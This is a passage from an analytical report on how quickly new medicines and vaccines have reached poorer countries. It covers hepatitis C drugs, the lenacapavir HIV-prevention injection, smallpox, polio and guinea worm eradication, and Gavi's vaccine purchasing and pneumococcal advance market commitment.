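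Gilead's original licence left out countries with 46% of the people who needed treatment, according to Bognar and colleagues. Most of these were middle-income countries with many patients, such as Brazil, China, Thailand and Morocco, where Gilead could hope to charge more than in Malawi or Nepal.

Some of these countries bargained over the price. Brazil negotiated $9,425 for a course of sofosbuvir. In 2015 Brazil and its neighbours, buying jointly through the Pan American Health Organization, got a course for $2,292 (Douglass, Pedrana and colleagues, 2018, *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*). That was the lowest price in the region, but still far above what Indian generics cost elsewhere.

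China rejected a patent application for sofosbuvir, and patient groups filed objections to patents in Argentina, Brazil, Ukraine and elsewhere. Malaysia issued a compulsory licence in 2017, the only one for these drugs as of 2018. Gilead responded by adding Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus to its voluntary licence, so Malaysia's decision also helped the other three countries.

Countries that were allowed to buy generics did not always treat many patients with them. Malaysia went from treating a few hundred people a year to about 4,800 in 2023. Nigeria has been buying Indian generics since 2015, but it imported only about 40,000 bottles over the next decade. A course takes at least three bottles, so that was enough for at most about 13,000 patients.

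### Why only one in five have been treated

WHO reports that only 20% of the people eligible for hepatitis C treatment since 2015 have received it. The eligible group includes people who have since been cured and no longer count as infected.

The 20% reflects gaps in both diagnosis and treatment. By 2024, health services had diagnosed 24 million people and treated 13 million, according to EMJ's *Viral Hepatitis Deaths Increased Despite Prevention Progress*. If 13 million is 20% of the people who needed treatment, the total was about 65 million, so roughly 37% got a diagnosis and 54% of those got the drugs.

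0.37 × 0.54 ≈ 0.20

Treating every diagnosed patient would have raised treatment coverage to only 37% of infected people. The other 63% did not know they were infected, and a lower price could not have helped them without a test. But 11 million people had been diagnosed but not treated, so a lack of testing is not the only problem.

By 2007, 11 years after combination therapy began, HIV treatment had reached 9% of patients, a smaller share than hepatitis C treatment reached in the same time. But HIV programmes kept growing, while the number of people treated for hepatitis C each year has fallen sharply since 2019. The table shows estimates, in thousands of people, from *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023* (Polaris Observatory Collaborators, 2025).

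| Year | World | Egypt | Pakistan | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,770 | 827 | 228 | 260 | 3 |
| 2016 | 1,748 | 342 | 360 | 231 | 33 |
| 2017 | 1,777 | 479 | 349 | 208 | 21 |
| 2018 | 1,484 | 226 | 354 | 187 | 15 |
| 2019 | 2,731 | 1,600 | 324 | 195 | 11 |
| 2020 | 796 | 15 | 154 | 147 | 8 |
| 2021 | 729 | 5 | 143 | 133 | 7 |
| 2022 | 780 | 3 | 176 | 142 | 5 |
| 2023 | 802 | 0.3 | 194 | 142 | 6 |

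The figures combine national registries, drug sales and expert estimates. Egypt's early numbers are especially uncertain because many patients there bought the drugs privately. Still, about 800,000 people a year were getting treatment by 2023, fewer than the 900,000 who WHO estimates caught the virus in 2024. At the 2023 pace, treatment would not reach half of the 62 million people infected at the start until the mid-2040s, more than 30 years after the first approval.

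Low-income countries treated about 149,000 people for hepatitis C over the decade, roughly 1% of the world total, and nearly half of them were in Rwanda.

When the drugs arrived, most countries already had diagnosed patients waiting for something better than interferon. The number of people treated rose as these patients came forward and fell once they were cured. In rich countries it fell even as prices dropped. In Pakistan, where generics cost as little as $45 a course, patients paid for more than 70% of treatments themselves, and the number treated fell after 2019 as fewer people remained who knew they were infected and could pay. The pandemic made the decline steeper, but in rich countries the decline had begun before 2020.

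Diagnosis often doesn't lead to treatment either. Polaris Observatory Collaborators cite studies suggesting that about a third of diagnosed people seek treatment within three years, another third do so if health workers contact them, and the rest need more help. Low- and middle-income countries also appear to let more than 15% of the drugs they buy expire, partly because clinics lack tests or diagnosed patients.

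Testing and outreach cost money, and hepatitis C has no equivalent of the donors that paid for HIV treatment. In 2023 CHAI helped arrange a deal in which two generic companies, Viatris and Hetero, offered the drugs to any low- or middle-income country for at most $60 a course. In return, a charity called The Hepatitis Fund promised to bring in orders for 16,000 courses, worth less than $1 million, within 18 months. The fund failed to raise the money, governments ordered little, and both companies had pulled out by late 2024.

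Small orders also raise the price. CHAI found that 85% of orders shipped from India between 2021 and 2025 were for fewer than 2,000 bottles, enough for about 670 patients. Buyers of sofosbuvir and daclatasvir as separate pills paid an average of $117 a course on orders of that size and $49 on orders above 8,000 bottles, or $58 excluding one very large Pakistani purchase. At $58 a course, a small buyer could treat twice as many patients for the same money by joining a large order.

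Some manufacturers are leaving the lowest-priced part of the market. The Global Fund and other pooled purchasers buy only medicines that have passed WHO's quality review, known as prequalification. To keep a medicine prequalified, its manufacturer must pay fees and undergo repeated inspections, which is hard to justify when few buyers require prequalification. Cipla let it lapse for its hepatitis C drugs, and only Viatris still has it for the pill combining sofosbuvir and daclatasvir. If Viatris gave it up too, pooled purchasers could no longer buy that pill. AbbVie has licensed another drug combination for 96 countries, but no generic company has brought it to market because demand is low.

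CHAI wants donors to spend more on hepatitis C, so it has a reason to stress these risks. Its shipment records also leave out sales within India and drugs made outside India. Deliveries of daclatasvir have grown in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan since 2023, which suggests that demand is recovering in a few large countries.

### Egypt

Egypt is the main exception. It had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, mainly because a government campaign against schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, spread the virus through unsterile injections between the 1950s and 1980s. By 2015 hepatitis C caused 7.6% of all deaths in the country. Egypt had set up a national hepatitis C committee in 2006, years before the new drugs existed, and already had treatment centres and a patient registry to build on.

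The Egyptian patent office rejected Gilead's patent application for sofosbuvir because it did not consider the molecule new. The government also negotiated a price of $300 a bottle for Gilead's branded drug, or $900 a course, a 99% discount on the US price. The discount applied only to patients in the public programme. Private buyers at first paid about $2,130 a bottle, according to Teaima, Al-Nuseirat and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmaceutical policies and regulations of oral antiviral drugs*.

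Even $900 was a lot for Egypt, which at first treated only the sickest patients and had long waiting lists. But no patent prevented local companies from making their own versions. The regulator approved the first generic sofosbuvir in October 2014, three months after Gilead's original. It also lifted its usual limit of 12 products per medicine, and the government exempted the drugs from taxes and customs duties. By January 2021, 44 Egyptian manufacturers were making 67 generic hepatitis C medicines. A course cost $84 by 2018, according to Douglass and colleagues, and the programme opened to all patients.

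By 2018, Egypt was running out of diagnosed patients to treat. It treated 226,000 people that year, less than half the previous year's number, although the drugs were cheap and millions of Egyptians were still infected. So in October 2018 the government began testing the whole adult population. It screened 35 million people in the first six months and eventually more than 60 million. In 2019 it treated 1.6 million people, seven times as many as the year before. The drugs had not changed, so the increase is strong evidence that a lack of diagnosis had been limiting treatment.

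The government and public health insurance paid for most of the treatment, and a World Bank loan helped finance the screening campaign. Patients without insurance got the drugs free. Egypt had treated about 3.5 million people by 2023. That year, the World Health Organization found that Egypt had diagnosed 87% of people with hepatitis C and treated 93% of those diagnosed, or 81% of everyone with the disease. Egypt, a lower-middle-income country, had therefore passed 50% coverage within ten years of the drug's first approval, which meets the standard implied by Amodei's forecast.

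Other countries would find it hard to copy everything Egypt did. Egypt's drug industry supplies 82% of the medicines Egyptians use, by volume, and the disease was so common that mass testing found patients quickly. Rwanda, a much poorer country, bought its drugs from India and screened more than 10 million people to treat about 65,000. That is roughly 160 tests per patient, about four times as many as Egypt needed. Rwanda still reduced the share of its people with hepatitis C to below 1%, and CHAI's *Lessons from a decade of progress* attributes this to government leadership, cheap drugs and the use of existing HIV clinics.

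### Rationing and flat fees in rich countries

Rich countries had the money and the clinics, but many restricted the drugs because of the price. In the United States, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, gets a rebate of at least 23.1% on new branded drugs. Before paying for hepatitis C treatment, many states still required patients to have advanced liver damage, to have stopped using drugs or alcohol, or to see a specialist. In a review of 35 European countries and jurisdictions, 46% required at least moderate liver scarring and 17% required patients to have stopped using illegal drugs.

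These limits made some economic sense. Rosenthal and Graham describe a model in which treating a 55-year-old cost $100,000. Each additional year of healthy life cost $37,300 for a patient with moderate scarring and $242,900 for one with no scarring. On those figures, an insurer might reasonably wait for the price to fall. But the model left out the people whom untreated patients go on to infect. In another model that included them, treating 5% of all patients each year did more good than treating the sickest first.

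A flat-fee contract, sometimes called a subscription, removes the buyer's reason to ration the drug. The buyer pays a fixed or capped amount each year and gets as many courses of treatment as it needs. It pays nothing more for the drug when it treats another patient, and the seller loses only the cost of making the pills. The seller also knows roughly how much it will earn.

Australia agreed to such a contract in 2016. The contract capped annual spending at about A$250 million and required the companies to cover any treatment beyond that. General practitioners could prescribe the drugs, and patients qualified regardless of the state of their liver or whether they used illegal drugs. In the first 16 months, Australia treated about 43,000 people, or 19% of those infected, for less than US$8,000 each, according to Douglass and colleagues.

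The number of patients treated then fell every year until 2022. Below the cap, the government is thought to pay A$12,000 to A$15,000 per course, so it reaches the cap only when it treats roughly 17,000 to 21,000 people a year. Australia has treated fewer than that since 2018, which means each additional patient costs the government money again. By 2023 it had treated 111,000 people, about half of those infected at the start. That is well below Egypt's coverage, even though Australia is far richer and charged patients little for the drugs.

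Louisiana tried a similar approach in 2019. A Gilead subsidiary agreed to supply as much of a sofosbuvir combination as the state needed for people on Medicaid and in state prisons, in return for a capped annual payment. Treatment rose several-fold at first, then slowed, and the state missed its target of treating about 31,000 people by the end of 2024.

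## Lenacapavir, the twice-yearly injection against HIV

Gilead also makes lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months at a time. This time it licensed generic manufacturers before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, and donors promised in advance to buy it. The first generic doses reached Africa 17 months after US approval. But few people have received the drug so far, and Brazil, which hosted some of the trials, still can't buy the generic.

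### The drug and its trials

HIV carries its genes inside a protein shell called the capsid. Lenacapavir disrupts the capsid at several stages of the virus's life cycle, which stops HIV from multiplying in human cells, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's health agency Anvisa approves long-acting HIV prevention drug with six-month injection* (2026). A health worker injects the drug under the skin of the abdomen, where it dissolves slowly.

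Taking a drug to avoid catching HIV is called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. Daily PrEP pills have existed since 2012 and work well for people who take them, but many people skip doses or stop taking them.

Gilead tested the injection in two large trials. PURPOSE 1 enrolled girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda. Researchers randomly assigned 2,134 of them to lenacapavir, 2,136 to a newer daily pill and 1,068 to the standard daily pill. Every participant got both injections and pills, one of which was a placebo, so nobody knew who was getting which drug. None of the participants on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 39 on the newer pill and 16 on the standard one.

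The trial had no placebo group, because withholding pills that work would have been unethical. Researchers instead tested everyone who came forward to join, and used the results to estimate that women in the same places caught HIV at a rate of 2.4 infections per 100 women per year without PrEP. The rates among women assigned to the two types of pill were only slightly lower, at 2.0 and 1.7, and blood tests showed that most of these women were not taking the pills regularly.

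PURPOSE 2 enrolled men, transgender people and non-binary people who have sex with male partners, in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and the United States. Two of the 2,179 people on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with nine of the 1,086 on the standard pill. The infection rate on lenacapavir was 96% below the estimated rate without PrEP and 89% below the rate on the pill. The results of both trials were so clear that Gilead ended the blinded comparisons early, in 2024, and offered everyone the injection.

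Lenacapavir improves one of the weakest steps in HIV prevention, keeping people on the drug. More than 90% of trial participants came back for their injections on time. Ordinary clinics may not do as well, since trial staff work hard to keep people enrolled.

### Seventeen months to the first generic

In October 2024, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to make lenacapavir for 120 countries. Two months later, the United States and the Global Fund announced a plan to supply the drug to 2 million people once regulators approved it, according to CSIS's *The Lenacapavir Partnership and the Evolution of U.S. Foreign Assistance*. US regulators approved it for HIV prevention in June 2025.

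The table compares the main steps with those for HIV treatment, counting from the start of combination therapy in 1996.

| Step | Lenacapavir | Time from US approval | HIV treatment | Time from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for many generic makers | October 2024 | 8 months before | Medicines Patent Pool founded, 2010 | 14 years |
| Large donor commitment | December 2024 | 6 months before | Global Fund begins work, 2002 | 6 years |
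| Low generic price | September 2025 ($40 a year) | 3 months | Cipla's offer, February 2001 ($350 a year) | 5 years |
| Originator's drug reaches Africa through an international scheme | November 2025 | 5 months | UNAIDS scheme in Uganda, 1998 | 2 years |
| Tentative US approval of a generic | 2 November 2026 | 16 months | January 2005 | 9 years |
| Zambia turns to generics | First shipment, 25 November 2026 | 17 months | Decision to import, 2002 | 6 years |

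"Tentative" approval means that the generic meets the US regulator's standards but can't be sold in the United States until Gilead's patent expires, as ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) explains. The approval still matters abroad because donors accept it as proof of quality. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) lists the next deliveries as Uganda within days and Zimbabwe in early 2027.

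The early licences probably saved the most time. Dr. Reddy's, the Indian company that made the first generic, won approval 25 months after signing its licence. Gilead licensed its hepatitis C drug nine months after US approval. If it had waited as long with lenacapavir, and Dr. Reddy's had still needed 25 months, the generic would have arrived in the spring of 2028.

Donors also paid to speed up the generics. Unitaid funded CHAI and Wits RHI, a South African research institute, to help Dr. Reddy's develop its version and agree on a price of $40 per person per year. The Gates Foundation made a similar deal with Hetero, another Indian company, offering money upfront and guaranteeing a certain volume of sales, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). The hepatitis C deal had no such guarantee, and it collapsed in 2024 when the promised orders never came.

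Generic versions of lenacapavir came unusually fast, even for an HIV drug. Generics of similar medicines usually take six years or more from the publication of the final trials, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Edging closer to lenacapavir access in low- and middle-income countries* (2025). Lenacapavir's took a little over two years. An older PrEP injection, cabotegravir, won US approval in December 2021, and its maker, ViiV, also licensed generic companies but expects generics only in 2028.

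The comparison with 1996 also somewhat favors lenacapavir. Regulators in Europe and the United States first approved the drug in 2022, as a treatment for people whose HIV resists other medicines, and the first generic came about four years later. The earlier HIV treatments also had to wait for the creation of the Global Fund, PEPFAR and Unitaid, which already existed when lenacapavir arrived. A new drug for a disease without such institutions would not have this head start.

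### How many people have received it

Zambia and Eswatini began giving injections around 1 December 2025, using Gilead's own product. By March or April 2026, about 11,000 people in low- and middle-income countries had started (CHAI, *Flash Market Update*, 2026). By July, nearly 66,000 had started in nine African countries (aidsmap, *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*, 2026). In early November, the number across Africa was more than 125,000, according to CHAI's chief executive (quoted in Cullinan, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, 2026).

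These are counts of people who have ever started, so they include anyone who did not return for a second injection.

The rollout is growing fast but is well behind its targets. In May, CHAI expected donors' orders to reach more than 600,000 people in 2026. With two months left in the year, programmes had reached about a fifth of that number. In April, the United States and the Global Fund raised their longer-term goal from 2 million people to 3 million by the end of 2028, according to The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026). Between July and November, about 18,000 people started the injections each month. Reaching 3 million in time would require an average of about 110,000 a month, six times as many.

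Even 3 million would be a small share of the people who could benefit. UNAIDS wants about 20 million people to be on PrEP, including pills, by 2030. AVAC (2026), a group that campaigns for HIV prevention, counts the donors' commitment as 3 million person-years over three years, which would protect an average of 1 million people at a time, or 5% of the UNAIDS target. The 125,000 people who have started so far are 0.6% of the target, a smaller share than the 1% of people with HIV who were getting treatment at the end of 2002.

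Some clinics have already run short of the drug. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses so that people who had started could get their next injection, and turned new clients away. In Mozambique, fewer people started in the weeks before July because clinics lacked both the drug and the supplies for the blood test that people need before their first injection.

Gilead says it can supply 7.5 million person-years of lenacapavir over three years, which AVAC calculates is 4.3 million more than donors have committed to buy. If Gilead's figure is right, donors' budgets and the pace of shipments are limiting access, rather than factory capacity. Gilead also restricts who can buy the drug. In poorer countries, Gilead supplies only programmes run by the Global Fund and PEPFAR and a few research projects. In a statement carried by allAfrica as *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible*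 (2026), MSF says Gilead refused to sell it the drug for its own clinics.

Generics should lower the cost of lenacapavir. Gilead sells it to the Global Fund at no profit and does not publish the price, but AVAC reports it as roughly $100 per person per year. At the generic price of $40, the same budget would protect two and a half times as many people, before counting the cost of staff and testing.

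Donors' choices also affect who gets the drug. The United States is not supporting the rollout in South Africa, which has about 8 million people with HIV, more than any other country. It has also stopped funding most HIV services for sex workers, gay men and transgender people, according to Health Policy Watch's *New HIV Frontier* (2026). Some governments are still trying to reach these groups. In Kenya, outreach workers visited bars, brothels and truck stops, and more than 4,000 people from high-risk groups had started the injections by July.

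### The missing starter tablets

A shortage of tablets could slow the rollout further in 2027. The injection releases the drug slowly, so people starting it also take two lenacapavir tablets on the day of their first injection and two the next day to quickly raise the drug in their blood to a protective level. They don't need the tablets again if they keep up with the injections.

This makes the tablets a poor business. A company can sell a person injections every six months, but only four tablets, when that person starts. Starting 3 million people on the drug would take only 12 million tablets, and a manufacturer would still have to develop them and get them approved.

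Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports the companies' answers when campaigners asked them about this in November. One generic manufacturer did not plan to make the tablets and assumed that others would. Another planned to but was still months from applying for approval. Some seemed to be counting on Gilead, which replied that it had granted the licences and that supplying generics was now up to the licence holders.

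CHAI gives a more technical reason for the delay, that the tablets are complicated to make, but it also expects generic tablets to arrive after the generic injections. Until the tablets arrive, countries can use generic injections for people who started on Gilead's product, but they need Gilead's tablets to enrol anyone new under the approved instructions. The campaign Make Medicines Affordable fears that injections will sit unused in warehouses next year. Gilead already makes the tablets, so it could prevent this by promising to sell enough of them separately.

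### The countries left out

The Access to Medicine Foundation found that 17 of the 113 countries it tracks are outside Gilead's licence. These 17, which include Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, accounted for 19% of new HIV cases in 2023. Gilead's original hepatitis C licence left out 46% of the people in need, a larger share.

Brazil has the most public dispute with Gilead. Its regulator approved lenacapavir for prevention in January 2026, and the government provides PrEP for free. On 30 July the health ministry offered up to $400 per person, ten times the generic price, and Gilead turned it down, according to Bahia Notícias' *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV*. In October, Brazil's price regulator set the maximum retail price at 20,900 reais per injection, according to Bahia Notícias' *Injeção semestral contra HIV terá preço máximo de R$ 20,9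 mil*. That is about $8,200 a year at July's exchange rate, about 20 times the ministry's offer, though public buyers normally pay less than the maximum.

Gilead describes the 120 licensed countries as having high rates of HIV and limited resources. In a statement republished by the University of Liverpool, it says that for middle-income countries outside the licence, it is pursuing tiered pricing and partnerships with governments. It has signed a memorandum with Fiocruz, Brazil's public health research and manufacturing institute, to look into producing the drug there. Gilead did not comment on the $400 offer.

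Brazil's income does not fully explain its exclusion. The health ministry points out that Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa have similar economies, and the licence covers all three. Gilead may expect Brazil to pay more. It may also worry that other governments would demand the same price as Brazil. At $400, Gilead would probably still make money on each person, since MSF puts the cost of production below $40.

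Critics say that countries which hosted the trials have a special claim to the drug, because communities that accept the burden of testing it should be able to afford it afterwards. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru all took part in PURPOSE 2, but none is in the licence. Gilead's Jared Baeten answered that everyone in the trials can keep getting lenacapavir until it becomes available in their country. That meets the company's duty to the participants, but it doesn't make the drug affordable for their wider communities. South Africa and Thailand hosted the same trial and are in the licence, so Gilead has neither consistently included host countries nor consistently excluded them.

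Brazil could override the patents, which may last until 2037, with a compulsory licence. It did this in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz after price talks with Merck failed. The price fell by almost 70%, and the number of patients on the drug rose by about 55%, according to MSF's *Brazil Lenacapavir Access Snapshot* (2026). MSF wants the government to issue a compulsory licence for lenacapavir too. A Brazilian campaign statement, Agência Aids' *Manifesto Paradas* (2026), calls for one if Gilead keeps its price high. The health ministry has instead pressed for a lower price and for production in Brazil.

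A compulsory licence would be harder to use this time. Gilead's terms forbid the six generic companies from supplying countries outside the list, even where no patent prevents it. *Licença da Gilead* (2026), by the Brazilian AIDS association ABIA, blames Gilead's decision to negotiate with the companies directly and argues that the Medicines Patent Pool could have secured the right for them to supply a country that issues a compulsory licence. Without that right, Brazil would need a new manufacturer. Its public laboratories are legally allowed to start development while the patents are in force, but Dr. Reddy's needed 25 months even with Gilead's know-how and donors' money.

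The ministry has meanwhile turned to cabotegravir, which people need injected every two months. ViiV offered it at a price the health minister called acceptable. When researchers in South Africa offered people a choice between cabotegravir and lenacapavir, 80% chose lenacapavir.

In September, Gilead reached an agreement with the Pan American Health Organization that could supply Latin American countries, including Brazil, but the agreement had no public price or delivery date. Brazil was still outside the generic licence in November (Nascimento, 2026, *FDA, a "Anvisa" dos EUA, aprova genérico do lacenapavir*).

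## Childhood vaccines and eradication campaigns

Vaccines support Amodei's forecast better than the drugs for HIV and hepatitis C do. In 2025 health services gave 85% of the world's infants three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to WHO's *Immunization coverage*. The final campaign against smallpox took about ten years. But the campaigns against polio and guinea worm, which Amodei also cites, have run for nearly 40 years, and some newer vaccines took 7 to 20 years to start reaching the poorest countries.

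### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was still spreading in about 30 countries and infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and poor countries paid most of it.

The smallpox vaccine suited places with few clinics. In freeze-dried form it lasted about a month at 37°C, so vaccinators could carry it without refrigeration. One dose protected people for years. A two-pronged needle let vaccinators reach about four times as many people with each batch, and people with no medical training could quickly learn to use it. Vaccination also left a scar, so the next team could see whom to skip.

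Smallpox was easy to track because nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill. The virus had no animal host, so once people stopped passing it on, it could not return from the wild.

At first the smallpox campaign aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. If a patient would otherwise infect five people, protecting four of them leaves one new infection per patient, and the outbreak stops growing. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that. His team instead searched for patients and vaccinated the people around each one. Smallpox takes about 12 days to cause symptoms, and vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevents the disease. The team could therefore surround an outbreak with immune people before the next patients became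 infectious. This method, later called ring vaccination, ended transmission in the area although the team had vaccinated fewer than half of the people.

The smallpox campaign would fit Amodei's ten-year window, but the vaccine dated from 1796, when Edward Jenner tested it. North America and most of Europe were free of smallpox by the early 1950s, about 25 years before Somalia.

### Polio and guinea worm

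In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, governments agreed to eradicate it by 2000. Cases have since fallen by more than 99%. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). But the last cases have been very hard to prevent. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases worldwide in 2026 by 24 October. Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice its total for all of 2025, and its health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026).

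Ring vaccination works poorly against polio because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, some 200 people may have carried the virus, most of them without knowing it. Vaccinators therefore have to reach nearly every young child repeatedly. Pakistan has run four large campaigns this year, each aimed at about 45 million children. The oral vaccine must be refrigerated and given in several doses, and where few children are immune, the weakened virus in it occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. The case counts above exclude outbreaks caused by these vaccine-derived viruses. Fighting, distrust and limits on house-to-house visits have also kept vaccinators from reaching some children in both countries.

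Guinea worm has come even closer to eradication, without a vaccine or drug. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, and if the patient cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae. Villagers can break the cycle by filtering their water and keeping patients out of ponds. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 10 in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

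The original deadline for eradicating guinea worm was 1995. The campaign is still running partly because the worm also infects animals. Researchers recognised in 2012 that dogs in Chad were carrying it, and countries have since found hundreds of infected animals a year.

### Which advantages a new product could share

The table compares these diseases with malaria, for which Amodei hopes AI will help produce a one-dose vaccine.

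| | Smallpox | Polio | Guinea worm | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine works without refrigeration | Yes | No | No vaccine | No |
| One dose is enough | Yes | No | No vaccine | No |
| Infections are visible | Nearly all | About 1 in 200 | Nearly all, after a year | Many cause no symptoms |
| Spreads only between people | Yes | Yes | No, also infects dogs | No, mosquitoes carry it |

AI may well help researchers design a vaccine that survives heat and works after one dose, but a better vaccine cannot give a disease a visible rash or remove its animal host. A cheap, accurate test could partly make up for hidden infections, but health workers would still have to test people who feel well.

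Amodei's forecast also covers cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but these mostly don't spread from person to person, so no campaign could eradicate them by stopping transmission. Health services would have to find and treat new patients every year, as they do with HIV.

Price was a smaller problem for smallpox vaccination than it may be for a new medicine. No company had a patent on the basic vaccine, many countries made their own, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses. The company that owned the patent on the two-pronged needle charged the campaign no royalties.

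### Three routine vaccines

Most vaccines have to reach every new generation of children indefinitely. The table shows how long three of them took to reach the poorest countries through Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines there. Hepatitis B vaccine protects against a virus that causes liver cancer, pneumococcal vaccine against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis, and HPV vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The coverage figures come from the WHO.

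| Vaccine | First licence | Gavi-funded use begins | Years between | Global coverage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1981 | 2001 | 20 | 84% of infants |
| Pneumococcal | 2000 | 2009 | 9 | 71% of infants |
| HPV | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | 33% of girls |

A few poor countries started earlier. The Gambia began giving hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 as part of a study, and Rwanda began giving HPV vaccine in 2011 with doses donated by Merck.

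The wait before first use has become shorter, but HPV vaccine, which had the shortest wait, has by far the lowest coverage. Hepatitis B vaccine was easier to deliver because manufacturers combined it with the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, so babies got it at visits that health services already ran. HPV vaccine is for girls aged 9 to 14, and most poor countries had no routine system for vaccinating them.

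Timing also matters for the hepatitis B vaccine. Babies can catch the virus from their mothers at birth, so the World Health Organization recommends an extra dose within 24 hours. Only 43% of the world's newborns get that dose, and 11% in its African region. The vaccine costs well under a dollar, but many countries don't offer the birth dose, and many babies are born at home.

Late adoption and weak programmes account for about equal shares of the girls who miss the HPV vaccine. WHO/UNICEF's *Progress and Challenges with Achieving Universal Vaccine Access and Immunization Coverage* (2026) calculates that 35% of girls live in countries without the vaccine in their routine programme, and that programmes missed another 32%. The second figure is somewhat too high, because China introduced the vaccine in 2025 but has not reported how many girls got it. Vaccinations can also fall in large countries.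 Bangladesh vaccinated 1.3 million fewer girls than in 2024, which offset about half of the gain from 15 countries that had just introduced the vaccine.

HPV vaccination has recently sped up in the poorest countries. They had protected 95 million girls by the end of 2025, 79 million of them in the previous three years, according to Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026). Research showing that one dose works well helped, because the same supply could then protect two or three times as many girls. But 19 years after the first HPV vaccine was licensed, coverage in those countries was 29%, well short of the 50% that Amodei's forecast implies.

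### How Gavi buys vaccines

By the 1990s, competition from Asian manufacturers had cut the price of hepatitis B vaccine to around a dollar a dose, but many governments still could not afford it. The poorest countries did not use it widely until years later. Gavi began work in 2000 to help such governments pay for vaccines. It now supports 57 countries, chosen mainly by income, according to Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts* (2026).

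Gavi combines the countries' expected orders, and UNICEF asks manufacturers to bid for them. Each government pays part of the bill, starting at about 20 cents a dose in the poorest countries. As a country gets richer, its government pays a larger share, until it covers the full cost and leaves the scheme. Gavi can also raise money early through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which sells bonds and repays them from donors' long-term pledges.

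In 2025, average coverage across a range of vaccines tracked by Gavi reached 65% in the countries it supports, equal for the first time to the rest of the world. It had risen 16 percentage points in six years, mainly because countries added new vaccines.

The comparison favours poorer countries partly because some richer countries have low coverage. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage is 92% in WHO's South-East Asia region but 34% in its Western Pacific region, where most of the children live in China, which leaves the vaccine out of its free national programme. China is too rich to qualify for Gavi's support, much as Brazil is excluded from Gilead's licence for lenacapavir.

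Gavi has had less success where governments barely function. WHO and UNICEF count 33 fragile or conflict-affected countries, which have 33% of the world's infants but 54% of those who have never been vaccinated. But Sudan raised its coverage with three doses of the basic childhood vaccine by 32 percentage points in 2025, while fighting continued.

### The pneumococcal advance market commitment

An advance market commitment is a donor's binding promise to help pay for a product that meets set terms. It addresses a bargaining problem. Once a company has built a factory to supply poor countries, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, so the company never recovers the cost of the factory. A company that expects this won't build the factory.

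In 2009, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund for pneumococcal vaccines. The first such vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it did not cover some strains common in Africa. GSK and Pfizer were finishing versions that covered more strains, which sold in rich countries for many times what poor countries could pay.

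Gavi and the receiving countries paid the basic price, which the contracts capped at $3.50 a dose. For a company's early doses, the fund paid as much as $3.50 more per dose. To qualify, a company had to sign a ten-year supply contract, and its share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply each year. Donors wanted 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million, 15% of the target, so each qualified for 15% of the fund, which was $225 million.

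At $3.50 a dose, $225 million would cover the top-up on the first 64 million of the 300 million doses each company had promised over ten years. If countries bought all 300 million at the capped price, a company would earn $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. If countries ordered little, it would earn much less, so it still had a reason to make a vaccine countries wanted.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that companies developed three vaccines under the scheme and countries immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which protects against severe diarrhoea and which Gavi bought without such a fund. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global average about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did.

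This single comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because other differences between the vaccines, such as supply problems, may also have affected the result. Kremer also had a stake in the result because he had helped develop the idea of advance market commitments. The 700,000 figure is an estimate of the lives saved by the vaccines, and Gavi might have saved some of those lives without the fund by buying the vaccines in the ordinary way.

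MSF argued that the price was still too high and wanted a full course of three doses to cost $5, less than half the $10.50 it cost at the cap. Other critics objected that most of the money rewarded two large companies for vaccines they had already developed for rich countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder answer that for a product so close to market, the main purpose was to get companies to build enough capacity, and that the supply contracts did so.

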